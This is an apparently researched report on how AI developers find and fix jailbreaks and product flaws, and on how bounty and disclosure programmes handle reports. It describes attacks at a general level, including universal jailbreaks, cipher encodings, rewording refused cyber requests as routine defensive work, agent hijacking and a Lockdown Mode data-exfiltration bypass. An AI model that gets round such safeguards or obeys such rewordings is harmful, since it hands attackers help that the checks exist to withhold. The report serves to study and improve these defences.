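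OpenAI's account covers May to August 2025, when the institute tested the company's safeguards against biological misuse. The two teams met about once a week, and the institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports. Some reports led OpenAI to change its products, others to correct how it enforced its policies, and others to train its classifiers. OpenAI also tested its monitoring system against a set of universal jailbreaks the institute had found.

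By OpenAI's account, the institute thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Late in the testing, developing a universal jailbreak set off so many warnings that an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before finishing one. OpenAI had turned off bans for the testers and given them information that attackers wouldn't have, so they could find some weaknesses that would otherwise have been much harder to reach.

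Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes both narrow and broad fixes. Anthropic patched some specific weaknesses in its early classifiers, but it restructured its safeguards to address a whole class of attack after the testers built a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges. It also improved its detection systems after reports of cipher attacks, and said these systems could now block disguised content "regardless of encoding method". That was too optimistic, since some complex ciphers still got most requests past a newer Anthropic classifier in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

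Neither company dates its individual jailbreak fixes. The AI Security Institute and NIST, which houses the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), refer readers to the companies' own posts.

OpenAI does give a time for one repair. In July 2025, CAISI reported two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. By combining the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, CAISI's testers could take over the computer and impersonate the user on other websites about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. But these were partly conventional software flaws, and the attack was not a jailbreak, so we can't assume that OpenAI could repair a jailbreak as quickly.

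Later reports from the UK institute are less reassuring. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that the jailbreak worked in longer conversations where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

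The AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's system card. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks. The institute expected further testing to find similar ones, so it evidently didn't think OpenAI had blocked the underlying methods. In February 2026, the institute also announced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which speeds up its search for attacks.

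In a New York Times article republished by The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Davies described what developers usually do: "They try to fix it, report something back to us." Outsiders rarely learn what the developer reported or when.

### An ordinary flaw: ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

A conventional repair can be much simpler, as a recent flaw in ChatGPT shows. Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people who handle sensitive data, limits or turns off features that connect ChatGPT to the web or outside services, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. This makes it harder for an attacker to use hidden instructions to send a user's data elsewhere.

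On 5 November 2026, the security company Check Point disclosed a way to bypass ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode. The weakness was in a feature that previews web pages inside ChatGPT, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). Pop-up windows could escape the preview's restrictions and send chat data out.

OpenAI told Check Point on 18 September that it had removed two permissions from the preview, according to Duggan (2026) in *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup*. Check Point then retried its method and found that it no longer worked, as Antipov (2026) also reports in *У ChatGPT нашли выход из режима изоляции*. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that OpenAI made the change on its own servers.

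OpenAI could find and remove the permissions that caused the problem, and Check Point could then test whether the escape still worked. A developer can't remove a model's ability to read ciphers in the same way, and a model that refuses in one test may still comply on the next attempt. But a conventional fix can also be narrow. A week before Check Point's disclosure, another company, Parameter Labs, had described a separate flaw in the same preview feature, one that let an attacker take over a user's account.

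We don't know how long the Lockdown Mode fix took, because the published accounts don't give the date when Check Point reported the flaw. Check Point waited seven weeks after OpenAI's fix, from 18 September to 5 November, before publishing. The preview feature dates from February 2026, so the flaw can't have existed for much more than seven months before the fix.

It is also unclear when the developer first heard about another flaw that Check Point discovered. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) came out on 30 March, and The Hacker News (2026) reported that OpenAI had fixed the flaw on 20 February.

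Some ordinary flaws remain unfixed for longer. On 10 December 2024, the security company Tenable (2025) first asked OpenAI for a security contact to report a way around ChatGPT's check for unsafe links. OpenAI had still not deployed a fix when Tenable published its findings the following year.

### How long the known fixes took

The table includes cases with no usable interval because leaving them out would make fixes look faster than the evidence shows. "Developer alone" means no outside source independently supports the timing.

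| Case | Type of flaw | Time from report to fix | Source of the timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum prompts on GPT-3.5, 2023 | Jailbreaks | Roughly 5–10 months, counted from an early public prompt | Shen and colleagues' tests |
| ChatGPT link check, 2024–25 | Product flaw | Still unfixed at publication | Tenable |
| UK institute's reports on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, 2025 | Jailbreaks and configuration flaws | No dates for individual fixes | Developer alone |
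| CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | Product flaws combined with agent hijacking | Within one business day | Developer alone |
| US and UK reports on Anthropic's classifiers, by September 2025 | Jailbreaks and related attacks | No dates for individual fixes | Developer alone |
| ChatGPT's hidden outbound channel, 2026 | Product flaw | Unknown; fixed 20 February | The Hacker News |
| UK institute's jailbreak of GPT-5.5, 2026 | Jailbreak | Unknown; final fix unverified | No interval published |
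| Rivasseau's ciphers, May 2026 | Jailbreak | Possible fixes after about 16 days (Google) and 20 days (Anthropic) | Rivasseau; the changes may be unrelated |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Jailbreak | A month at most | Dates of the report and relaunch |
| UK institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, 2026 | Jailbreaks | Before launch; no exact dates | Developer alone |
| Lockdown Mode, 2026 | Product flaw | Unknown; fixed by 18 September | Check Point, which confirmed the fix |

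The only precise interval is OpenAI's one business day, and that fix wasn't for a jailbreak. For jailbreaks, the best-supported range is a few weeks to several months. The longest estimate counts from publication because nobody knows when OpenAI first noticed the prompts. Developers may well fix some jailbreaks within hours, but they haven't published the dates that would show it.

Whether a fix is fast enough also depends on how quickly attackers can find another jailbreak. Suppose an attacker needs T hours to find a new jailbreak after each fix, and the developer then needs R hours to stop it. The attacker has a working jailbreak for R/(T+R) of the time. If T is six hours, as it was for the UK institute with GPT-5.5, and R is 24 hours, that share is 80%. Cutting R to six hours would reduce the share to 50%.

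Most attackers have less skill and less access than the institute, so their T would be longer. R may be longer too, because it starts when the jailbreak first works, and a criminal won't report it. But the formula shows why blocking the method is more useful than quickly blocking one wording. If the attacker has to start again with a new method, T may rise from minutes to hours or days.

### What a faster fix would cost

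A developer could stop many jailbreaks almost immediately by setting its classifiers to block anything suspicious, but this would also block many harmless requests, which vastly outnumber jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues' retrained detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks and wrongly blocked 0.1% of harmless requests. If one request in 10,000 were a jailbreak, a classifier with those error rates would stop 997 of the 1,000 jailbreaks in ten million requests. It would also block about 10,000 harmless requests, or about ten for every jailbreak it stopped.

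Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.38%. If that means percentage points, it is about one extra refusal per 260 harmless requests. That rate may be acceptable for a classifier that guards against biological weapons, but the extra refusals would mostly affect people with legitimate questions about biology. A developer that adds a new classifier in a hurry may not discover which customers it has blocked until they complain.

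Classifiers also take computing power. The first constitutional classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed, and they run on harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Adding another classifier for every new attack would soon take much more computing. Retraining an existing one avoids most of that increase, but the developer then has to check that it still catches the older attacks.

Developers therefore concentrate on the most dangerous subjects. Davies reports that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Davies attributes the improvement in safeguards mainly to such targeted investment, and much less to models becoming more capable. A jailbreak that produces fraud advice may go unfixed for a long time because the developer has focused on more dangerous subjects.

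In cybersecurity, a jailbreak fix can also block defenders, because someone who wants to repair a weakness in a program often asks the same questions as someone who wants to exploit it. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at using them in real attacks, and that defenders should benefit from this while the advantage lasts. It has therefore tried to make large-scale misuse harder without blocking everyday security work.

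OpenAI has also released a separate model for this work, and Help Net Security (2026) reports that *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often*. With such a model available, a developer can tighten the safeguards on its main model with less disruption to researchers, but it has to be careful about who gets the more permissive one.

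## What happened when the US government demanded a fix in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals because of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic never accepted that the jailbreak was serious, but it took the model offline for all users, trained a new classifier and brought the model back on 1 July. Few jailbreak fixes have such a well-documented timeline.

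### Launch, suspension and return

Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, which Anthropic called more capable than any model it had made generally available, had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was released only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. A broad enough jailbreak of Fable 5 could therefore have given the public something close to Mythos 5.

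| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Shortly afterwards | A hobbyist claims to have jailbroken Fable 5, and Anthropic disputes it |
| By 12 June | The government learns of a jailbreak reported by Amazon researchers |
| 12 June | The export-control order arrives, and Anthropic suspends both models |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
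| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on Fable 5 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier |

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on a Friday. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Willison (2026) ran a script to detect the cut-off and lost access at 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the order arrived.

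A note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on leading AI models. Strictly speaking, the order restricted who could use the models and did not demand a fix. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. If so, the company could not have learned from the letter what a fix would need to achieve.

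### The hobbyist's claim

The public claim came from Pliny the Liberator, a hobbyist well known for jailbreaks. Pliny said on X that a method using several AI agents had extracted useful information from Fable 5 on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. The evidence was screenshots and what Pliny presented as the model's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model.

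Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Pliny had only got the model to continue after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models. Anthropic's strongest protections are classifiers that run separately from the model, so they still work when a user gets past a refusal. The company also examined Pliny's examples and concluded that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information that was already public.

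The point about other models is plausible, because Fable 5 routes many sensitive requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers couldn't easily tell which model they were getting. The leaked system prompt is weak evidence either way, because Anthropic publishes its system prompts.

Much of the dispute is about what counts as a jailbreak. NIST's definition seems broad enough to include getting past a refusal in conversation. Anthropic replied that a "true" jailbreak must bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. By that standard, a user could defeat all of the model's own refusals without having jailbroken it. Anthropic also searched recent usage and found no sign that anyone had obtained truly dangerous material, but such a search can only find misuse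 that the company recognises.

### What the Amazon researchers found

The order followed a different discovery, by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner that also sells access to Claude through its cloud service. They had found that Fable 5 would carry out a request it had refused if they reworded it as routine defensive work.

Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the report and gave the fullest outside description in an assessment that Willison quotes. The researchers gave several Claude models open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. Fable 5 refused a direct request but complied with the reworded one, and the researchers then did several more steps by hand. According to Anthropic, the model identified a number of vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one.

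David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak. In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic didn't mention any earlier request for a fix. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", and it called the order a misunderstanding. The two accounts may be compatible. If Anthropic thought the model was behaving acceptably, it would have seen no urgent need for a fix, and officials who disagreed could easily have taken that for a refusal.

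The government's caution was defensible. Only safeguards separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5, and officials could not independently tell within a few days how far the technique would go. They also had reason not to rely solely on Anthropic's opinion, since the company had just launched the model and would lose money by withdrawing it. But a precaution that takes a model away from all its users needs better grounds than one successful rewording. Anthropic objected that the same standard would halt new releases across the industry, although it accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

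Anthropic's main evidence was a comparison in which it found that many weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, an attacker would have gained almost nothing from the answers in Amazon's report.

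The comparison provides less evidence about the technique itself, because the weaker models' success on easy vulnerabilities can't rule out that the same rewording could also work for ones that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, but its account doesn't describe any attempt to use it on harder targets.

The exploit is also awkward for Anthropic. On 12 June the company wrote of "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and didn't mention an exploit. It disclosed the exploit only in its account of 30 June. Anthropic then published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block, which included exploit development in a category of work that is common among security professionals but has a high potential for harm. By that list, the exploit looks more serious than the "routine defensive cybersecurity work" the company described,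 although it is hardly dangerous, since Haiku 4.5 can also write the demonstration.

Moussouris saw no grounds for export controls and told The Atlantic that this was just "the model working as intended". Anthropic had given Moussouris the report but wasn't paying for the assessment. Moussouris argued that defenders need a model that can find a flaw, repair it and write a test to confirm the repair works. Such a test often has to attempt the attack, so it may look much like an exploit. Moussouris concluded that Anthropic couldn't remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

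### What the new classifier blocks

Anthropic worked with the government on a classifier that targets the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It appears to patch the method and not just one wording, but Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it tested or how much it varied them. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 69 to have an even chance of getting at least one through. Anthropic also says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

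When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit. Unless Opus 4.8 refuses, the user might therefore get much the same help as before. The patch makes sense as a way to keep people from using Fable 5's greater abilities, but it probably did little to restrict the information that had alarmed the government.

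Moussouris's warning about the drawbacks was at least partly right. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, notes that the new classifier flags more harmless coding requests, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. Fable 5 was already very restrictive at launch, with a larger safety margin than any earlier release. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows it falling back to the older model 100% of the time on the programming test ProgramBench.

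Researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, also tested the safeguards. Anthropic reports that they found them "extraordinarily strong". Poireault repeats this as a verdict on the new version, but Anthropic's wording also covers the safeguards that Amazon had got round. The Commerce Department sent the order, so if Anthropic has represented CAISI's view fairly, the department's own experts thought highly of safeguards that the department had treated as grounds for taking a model offline. Anthropic's summary doesn't include any test results from CAISI.

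### How much the case says about speed

Anthropic had reviewed what it believed to be the relevant report by 12 June, and announced the classifier 18 days later. Unless Amazon's researchers found the technique before launch, the fix took at most three weeks, because the model had been out for only that long. It may have taken much less, since the 18 days also included talks with officials and CAISI's testing. Anthropic hasn't said when the classifier was ready.

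The talks may have mattered as much as the engineering. Willison quotes an Axios article that attributed the suspension to personality clashes. An unnamed source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the solution might simply be for everyone to feel "safe, secure and happy". Willison acknowledges that this is gossip, but if it is even partly true, we can't assume that Anthropic finished the fix on the day the government lifted the order.

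A later repair gives some idea of how long Anthropic takes under less pressure. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* described how the company had spent several weeks making an overly broad biology classifier more precise. It rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from experts, then retrained and retested the classifier. This repair was meant to block fewer harmless requests, the opposite of June's aim. But the two repairs took roughly the same time, and the June one left more false alarms for Anthropic to fix later. The emergency may have affected Anthropic's priorities and its tolerance for false alarms more than the speed of its work.

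Most people who report a jailbreak can't have the product taken off the market. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers usually listen to Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, but dispute how serious its findings are, set their own timetables for updates and don't guarantee they will act. Anthropic also disputed the severity of Amazon's finding, but it couldn't sell Fable 5 until the government was satisfied, so it had a strong reason to fix a flaw it considered minor. Rivasseau's cipher jailbreak produced more harmful answers from the models it worked on, yet there is no confirmed fix for it.

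Anthropic also had the researchers' evidence, help from Amazon and the government, and only one narrow technique to block. The model was offline, so nobody could use the jailbreak on it in the meantime. Developers normally make repairs while customers and attackers are using the model. The same order would have achieved much less for an open-weight model.

The case is an even poorer guide to which jailbreaks get governments' attention. In July, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* put the cost of developing a cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $24, while FAR.AI's testers found no universal jailbreak for the repaired Fable 5. Their result doesn't show how the unrepaired June version would have done, but the comparison suggests that a government trying to reduce the risk from jailbreaks would have had more to gain by looking at other models.

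### A scale for severity

Part of the trouble in June was that Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity. In July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

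An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get a level. The last column of the table is an inference from Anthropic's definitions.

| Axis | Scores low if | Scores high if | Does publishing the jailbreak raise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The answers match expert work or greatly speed up experts | No |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works for many targets or kinds of attack | No |
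| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try | Perhaps, if the release includes code that does the prompting |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or easy enough to find that it might as well be | Yes, to the maximum |

Suppose a researcher privately reports a jailbreak that gives experts some help with several kinds of attack. If Anthropic trusts the researcher to keep it confidential, the jailbreak scores zero for discoverability. If the researcher then posts it online, that score rises to the maximum, even though the model behaves as it did before. That could move the jailbreak up a level or more, depending on the other scores.

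Scoring a jailbreak higher when it is public makes sense as a measure of risk, because more people can use it. But a jailbreak reported confidentially then gets a lower score and perhaps a slower fix. Anthropic promises to begin preliminary countermeasures for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity, and it is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. It sets no deadline for finishing a fix at any severity level. A researcher whose confidential report gets a low rating could reasonably suspect that publishing the jailbreak would get it fixed faster.

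However, if a jailbreak adds no capability, the assessor rates it CJS-0 without considering how widely it has been published. If Anthropic's account of Pliny's screenshots is right, they would get that rating. The technique in Amazon's report presumably would too, since every weaker model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit. In that case, a jailbreak with the lowest rating on Anthropic's scale led to one of the most drastic government actions against an AI model so far.

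For jailbreaks that do get a score, the total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise. They might raise it if a jailbreak could be combined with another unfixed one, or if it revealed a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, even if it worked unreliably.

### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability made public in December 2021 in very widely used logging software. If somebody had jailbroken a model at that time and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. If somebody gets a jailbroken model to do the same thing today, the capability gain and the overall level are both zero, because every scanner already detects the vulnerability.

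A jailbreak that only finds a vulnerability scores lower for capability gain once that vulnerability is widely known, but a jailbreak scores higher for discoverability once it is widely known itself. A research paper that publishes both could therefore raise or lower the total score, unless the capability gain falls to zero.

The moving baseline also means a jailbreak's rating can fall without any patch. As other models improve, an attacker gains less from any particular jailbreak, even if the danger of attacks is growing because more tools can carry them out. A rival's weak safeguards could also make jailbreaks of Claude look less severe, if Anthropic counts what people can get from the rival's model as an existing tool. This method is defensible for measuring how much harm one more jailbreak adds, but it would be a poor way to judge whether the industry as a whole is getting safer.

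Security teams use CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, to decide which software flaws to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that people need a standard measure of severity for any security problem they will never completely solve, and that software security took two decades to learn this. One advantage of CVSS over Anthropic's draft scale is that it keeps a flaw's basic score separate from an optional adjustment for whether attackers have working exploit code, so a reader can see how much of the rating is due to publication. Anthropic's scale adds everything into one total, though an assessor could fix this by publishing the four scores alongside it.

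### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026, the effort moved to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on 10 November that the Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating system, which grades jailbreaks by how much capability they give an attacker, how broad their scope is and how easy they are to deploy.

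Those criteria closely match three of Anthropic's four axes, so the Forum seems to have kept most of the July design. It is unclear whether the Forum kept discoverability as a separate axis, folded it into ease of deployment or dropped it. If the Forum dropped it, publishing a jailbreak would no longer automatically raise its rating, and a developer could give a secret jailbreak and a public one the same priority.

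The change in who is behind the proposal is more certain. The July draft came from Anthropic and its Glasswing partners, whereas the Frontier Model Forum also represents OpenAI and Meta. As recently as September, the Forum listed no publication on grading jailbreaks, although its members had agreed in March 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. A common scale would make that exchange more useful, because a company receiving a warning could tell how urgent the sender thought it was.

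A proposal from the Forum doesn't oblige anyone to fix a jailbreak by a particular date. It also doesn't bind the US government, which could issue another order over a jailbreak that the industry rates as trivial. The proposal may not cover the developers with the most to fix, either. The Forum's membership announcements up to September don't mention xAI, the developer of Grok.

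## Where can a jailbreak be reported, and do developers act?

Someone who finds a jailbreak can report it to any of five large American developers, but the response depends on the company and the subject. OpenAI pays up to $50,000 and Anthropic up to $35,000 for universal jailbreaks in biology, if the finder signs a non-disclosure agreement. For most other jailbreaks, the finder can report by email or through a feedback button, but receives no payment and no deadline for a fix.

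### What five developers offer

The table covers jailbreaks only. All five companies also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding conventional security flaws.

| Developer and subject | How to report a jailbreak | Top reward | Can the finder publish? | Promised response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Private programme, by application | $50,000 | Not without permission | None published |
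| OpenAI, other subjects | Report form | None, with possible exceptions | No terms found | None published |
| Anthropic, biology | Private programme, by application, or a public form | $35,000 (private programme) | Not without permission, even after a fix (private programme) | None published |
| Anthropic, cyberattacks with Fable 5 | Open programme | None | Yes, once Anthropic agrees the timing | Quick first steps on the most severe, no deadline for a fix |
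| Anthropic, other subjects | Email | None | Yes, once Anthropic agrees the timing | Reply in three business days, but perhaps not for jailbreaks |
| Google | Feedback buttons in its products | None | Yes, with reasonable notice | None |
| Meta | Email address for its Llama models | None | Yes, after time to investigate | None published |
| xAI | Email to its safety team | None | No terms found | None published |

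OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March. It covers attacks that hijack a user's AI agent at least half the time, but not jailbreaks. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Few jailbreaks would qualify, because a developer can rarely identify a single thing to fix.

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) directs jailbreak reports to its user safety team, but the bug bounty rules it published in May 2026 give a different address. In both documents, Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and not to sue people who do research in good faith. But both exclude jailbreaks from the main scheme and then invite people to report them by email, so it isn't clear that either promise applies to jailbreaks. This matters because testing a model for harmful answers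 usually breaks the developer's terms of use.

Anyone can use a form on Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page to submit a universal jailbreak that reveals information about biological threats. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore overstate the problem, for biology at Anthropic, when they write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to send a jailbreak for biological or chemical weapons. The right team may not read the reports sent through the form, however, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have had to contact people they knew at developers to get attention.

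Meta's terms are less clear. According to the detailed entry in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on safety, Meta's bounty pays $500 to $30,000 but covers only privacy and security problems, such as extracting training data. The index's summary credits Meta with bounties that "cover catastrophic risk factors", which is hard to reconcile with the detailed entry. Barton-Cooper and Gleave list Meta among the companies that exclude jailbreaks.

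xAI, now called SpaceXAI, pays up to $20,000 for a critical security flaw. It asks people to send jailbreaks to its safety team instead, without saying what the team will do with them.

### The private biology programmes

OpenAI and Anthropic both set a fixed test for jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that, from a clean chat, got the model to answer all five of OpenAI's biology questions without triggering moderation. OpenAI would decide what to pay for a jailbreak that got answers to only some of the questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme ongoing and doubled the top reward.

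Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, accepted participants receive a secret set of questions and free access to a model with the company's current classifiers. Anthropic uses an internal rubric to judge how detailed and accurate the answers are, and pays accordingly. The top reward is now higher than the $15,000 Anthropic offered in August 2024. Higher rewards suggest that both companies want these reports, but don't show how many they receive.

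Participants in Anthropic's programme may reveal that it exists and that they take part, but they may not disclose any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without Anthropic's consent. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI's NDA for the GPT-5.5 programme covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, criticises NDAs in bug bounties generally. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote her asking why anyone would sign one to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when the finder may not get paid.

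Some secrecy is justified because the answers could help somebody make a weapon and publishing the test questions would spoil the test. A jailbreak that one company has fixed may still work on another company's model, which is a reason not to publish the prompt but a stronger reason to warn the other company. In its general policies, Anthropic promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws elsewhere, but its biology programme requires participants to get consent before disclosing a jailbreak to anyone outside. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it legally unclear whether participants may warn a second developer.

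They propose a narrower agreement that would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay. Researchers could also alert governments and any other developer whose models are vulnerable.

Current NDAs also make it harder to find out whether fixes last. A participant who retries old jailbreaks on each new model may know which ones work again, but can't publish that without permission. The NDAs may deter some capable testers from taking part. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a user of the technology forum Hacker News who was interested in OpenAI's biology bounty but thought the NDA was "a lot to ask". We can't tell from forum comments how many people feel the same way.

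### An open programme for cyber jailbreaks

After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks for that model. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can take part without signing an NDA, publish their findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other developers. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

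Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks than biological ones because of outside pressure, rather than a difference in the severity of the risks. The timing supports their view, since the programme followed a government order that had taken the model offline. But security researchers have a long tradition of publishing flaws, which Anthropic endorses, and biologists have no comparable tradition of publishing ways to make pathogens. That may also be part of the reason. Anthropic could still offer an open channel for reporting biological jailbreaks while keeping the dangerous details private.

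A right to publish "once timing is agreed" is weaker than a right to publish after a fixed period. In its bug bounty rules, Anthropic asks researchers not to disclose a flaw until they have its written confirmation, but it sets no deadline for giving it. A researcher who never hears back would have to break the rules to publish. Anthropic has since hired Lindsey Cerkovnik as head of vulnerability disclosure, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, so its practice may be changing.

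### Why Google doesn't pay for jailbreaks

Google launched a separate bounty programme for its AI products on 6 October 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that it pays up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses. The programme excludes jailbreaks. Google says fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", which do not suit a programme meant to give researchers timely rewards. OpenAI once gave much the same reason on its bounty page, where it described model safety problems as unlike "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

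Brown and Jaycox (2024), writing from inside Google in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, gave three reasons why jailbreaks are hard to handle in a bug bounty program. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, so it is hard to say which users it harms. Google pays the first person to report a bug, but it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same. And a model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks, so fixing them all may not be feasible.

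Duplicates are a real problem, because FAR.AI's building blocks alone combine into millions of different attacks, and Google could hardly pay for each one. OpenAI and Anthropic reduce the problem by paying only for universal jailbreaks that pass a set test. The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session is weaker, because a bioweapon or a cyberattack could harm people who aren't Google customers.

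Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that fixes don't always take long, since some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The experiment by Peng and colleagues supports this, since one example of each attack was enough to train an effective classifier. Google is probably right that nobody can quickly make a model resistant to jailbreaks in general, but that doesn't justify leaving a particular jailbreak in place when a classifier could soon stop it.

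Google could accept detailed jailbreak reports without paying for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback tools that Google recommends instead. When they gave an answer a thumbs-down, they could mark it as unsafe, but they got no acknowledgement and could not follow what happened. A separate form for legal complaints came with a warning that Google might take no action. Neither tool let them explain the method behind a jailbreak, which a developer would need to know to block more than one wording.

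Brown and Jaycox describe a difficulty that a better form wouldn't solve. When Google's staff can't reproduce a reported problem, they don't know whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the problem "just happens about once every hundred times". A busy team that gives up after ten tries will usually miss a problem that rare and wrongly dismiss the report.

### What happened to the reports

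In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and attached screenshots of several very harmful answers, including guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. On 12 June 2026, Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, reported a flaw in Grok's safeguards to the same address and also received an automated reply.

Mindgard's jailbreak got Grok to produce sexual and violent images. According to Axios's *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), Mindgard supplied a video of it still working a month after the report. Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried the prompt, but Mindgard said repeated attempts could eventually succeed. xAI may have weakened the jailbreak without telling anyone, or Axios may have made too few attempts. xAI didn't answer Axios's request for comment.

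Developers pay more attention to reports from FAR.AI, which tests models for several of them before release, but they still decide whether and when to act. An unknown researcher can't expect better treatment.

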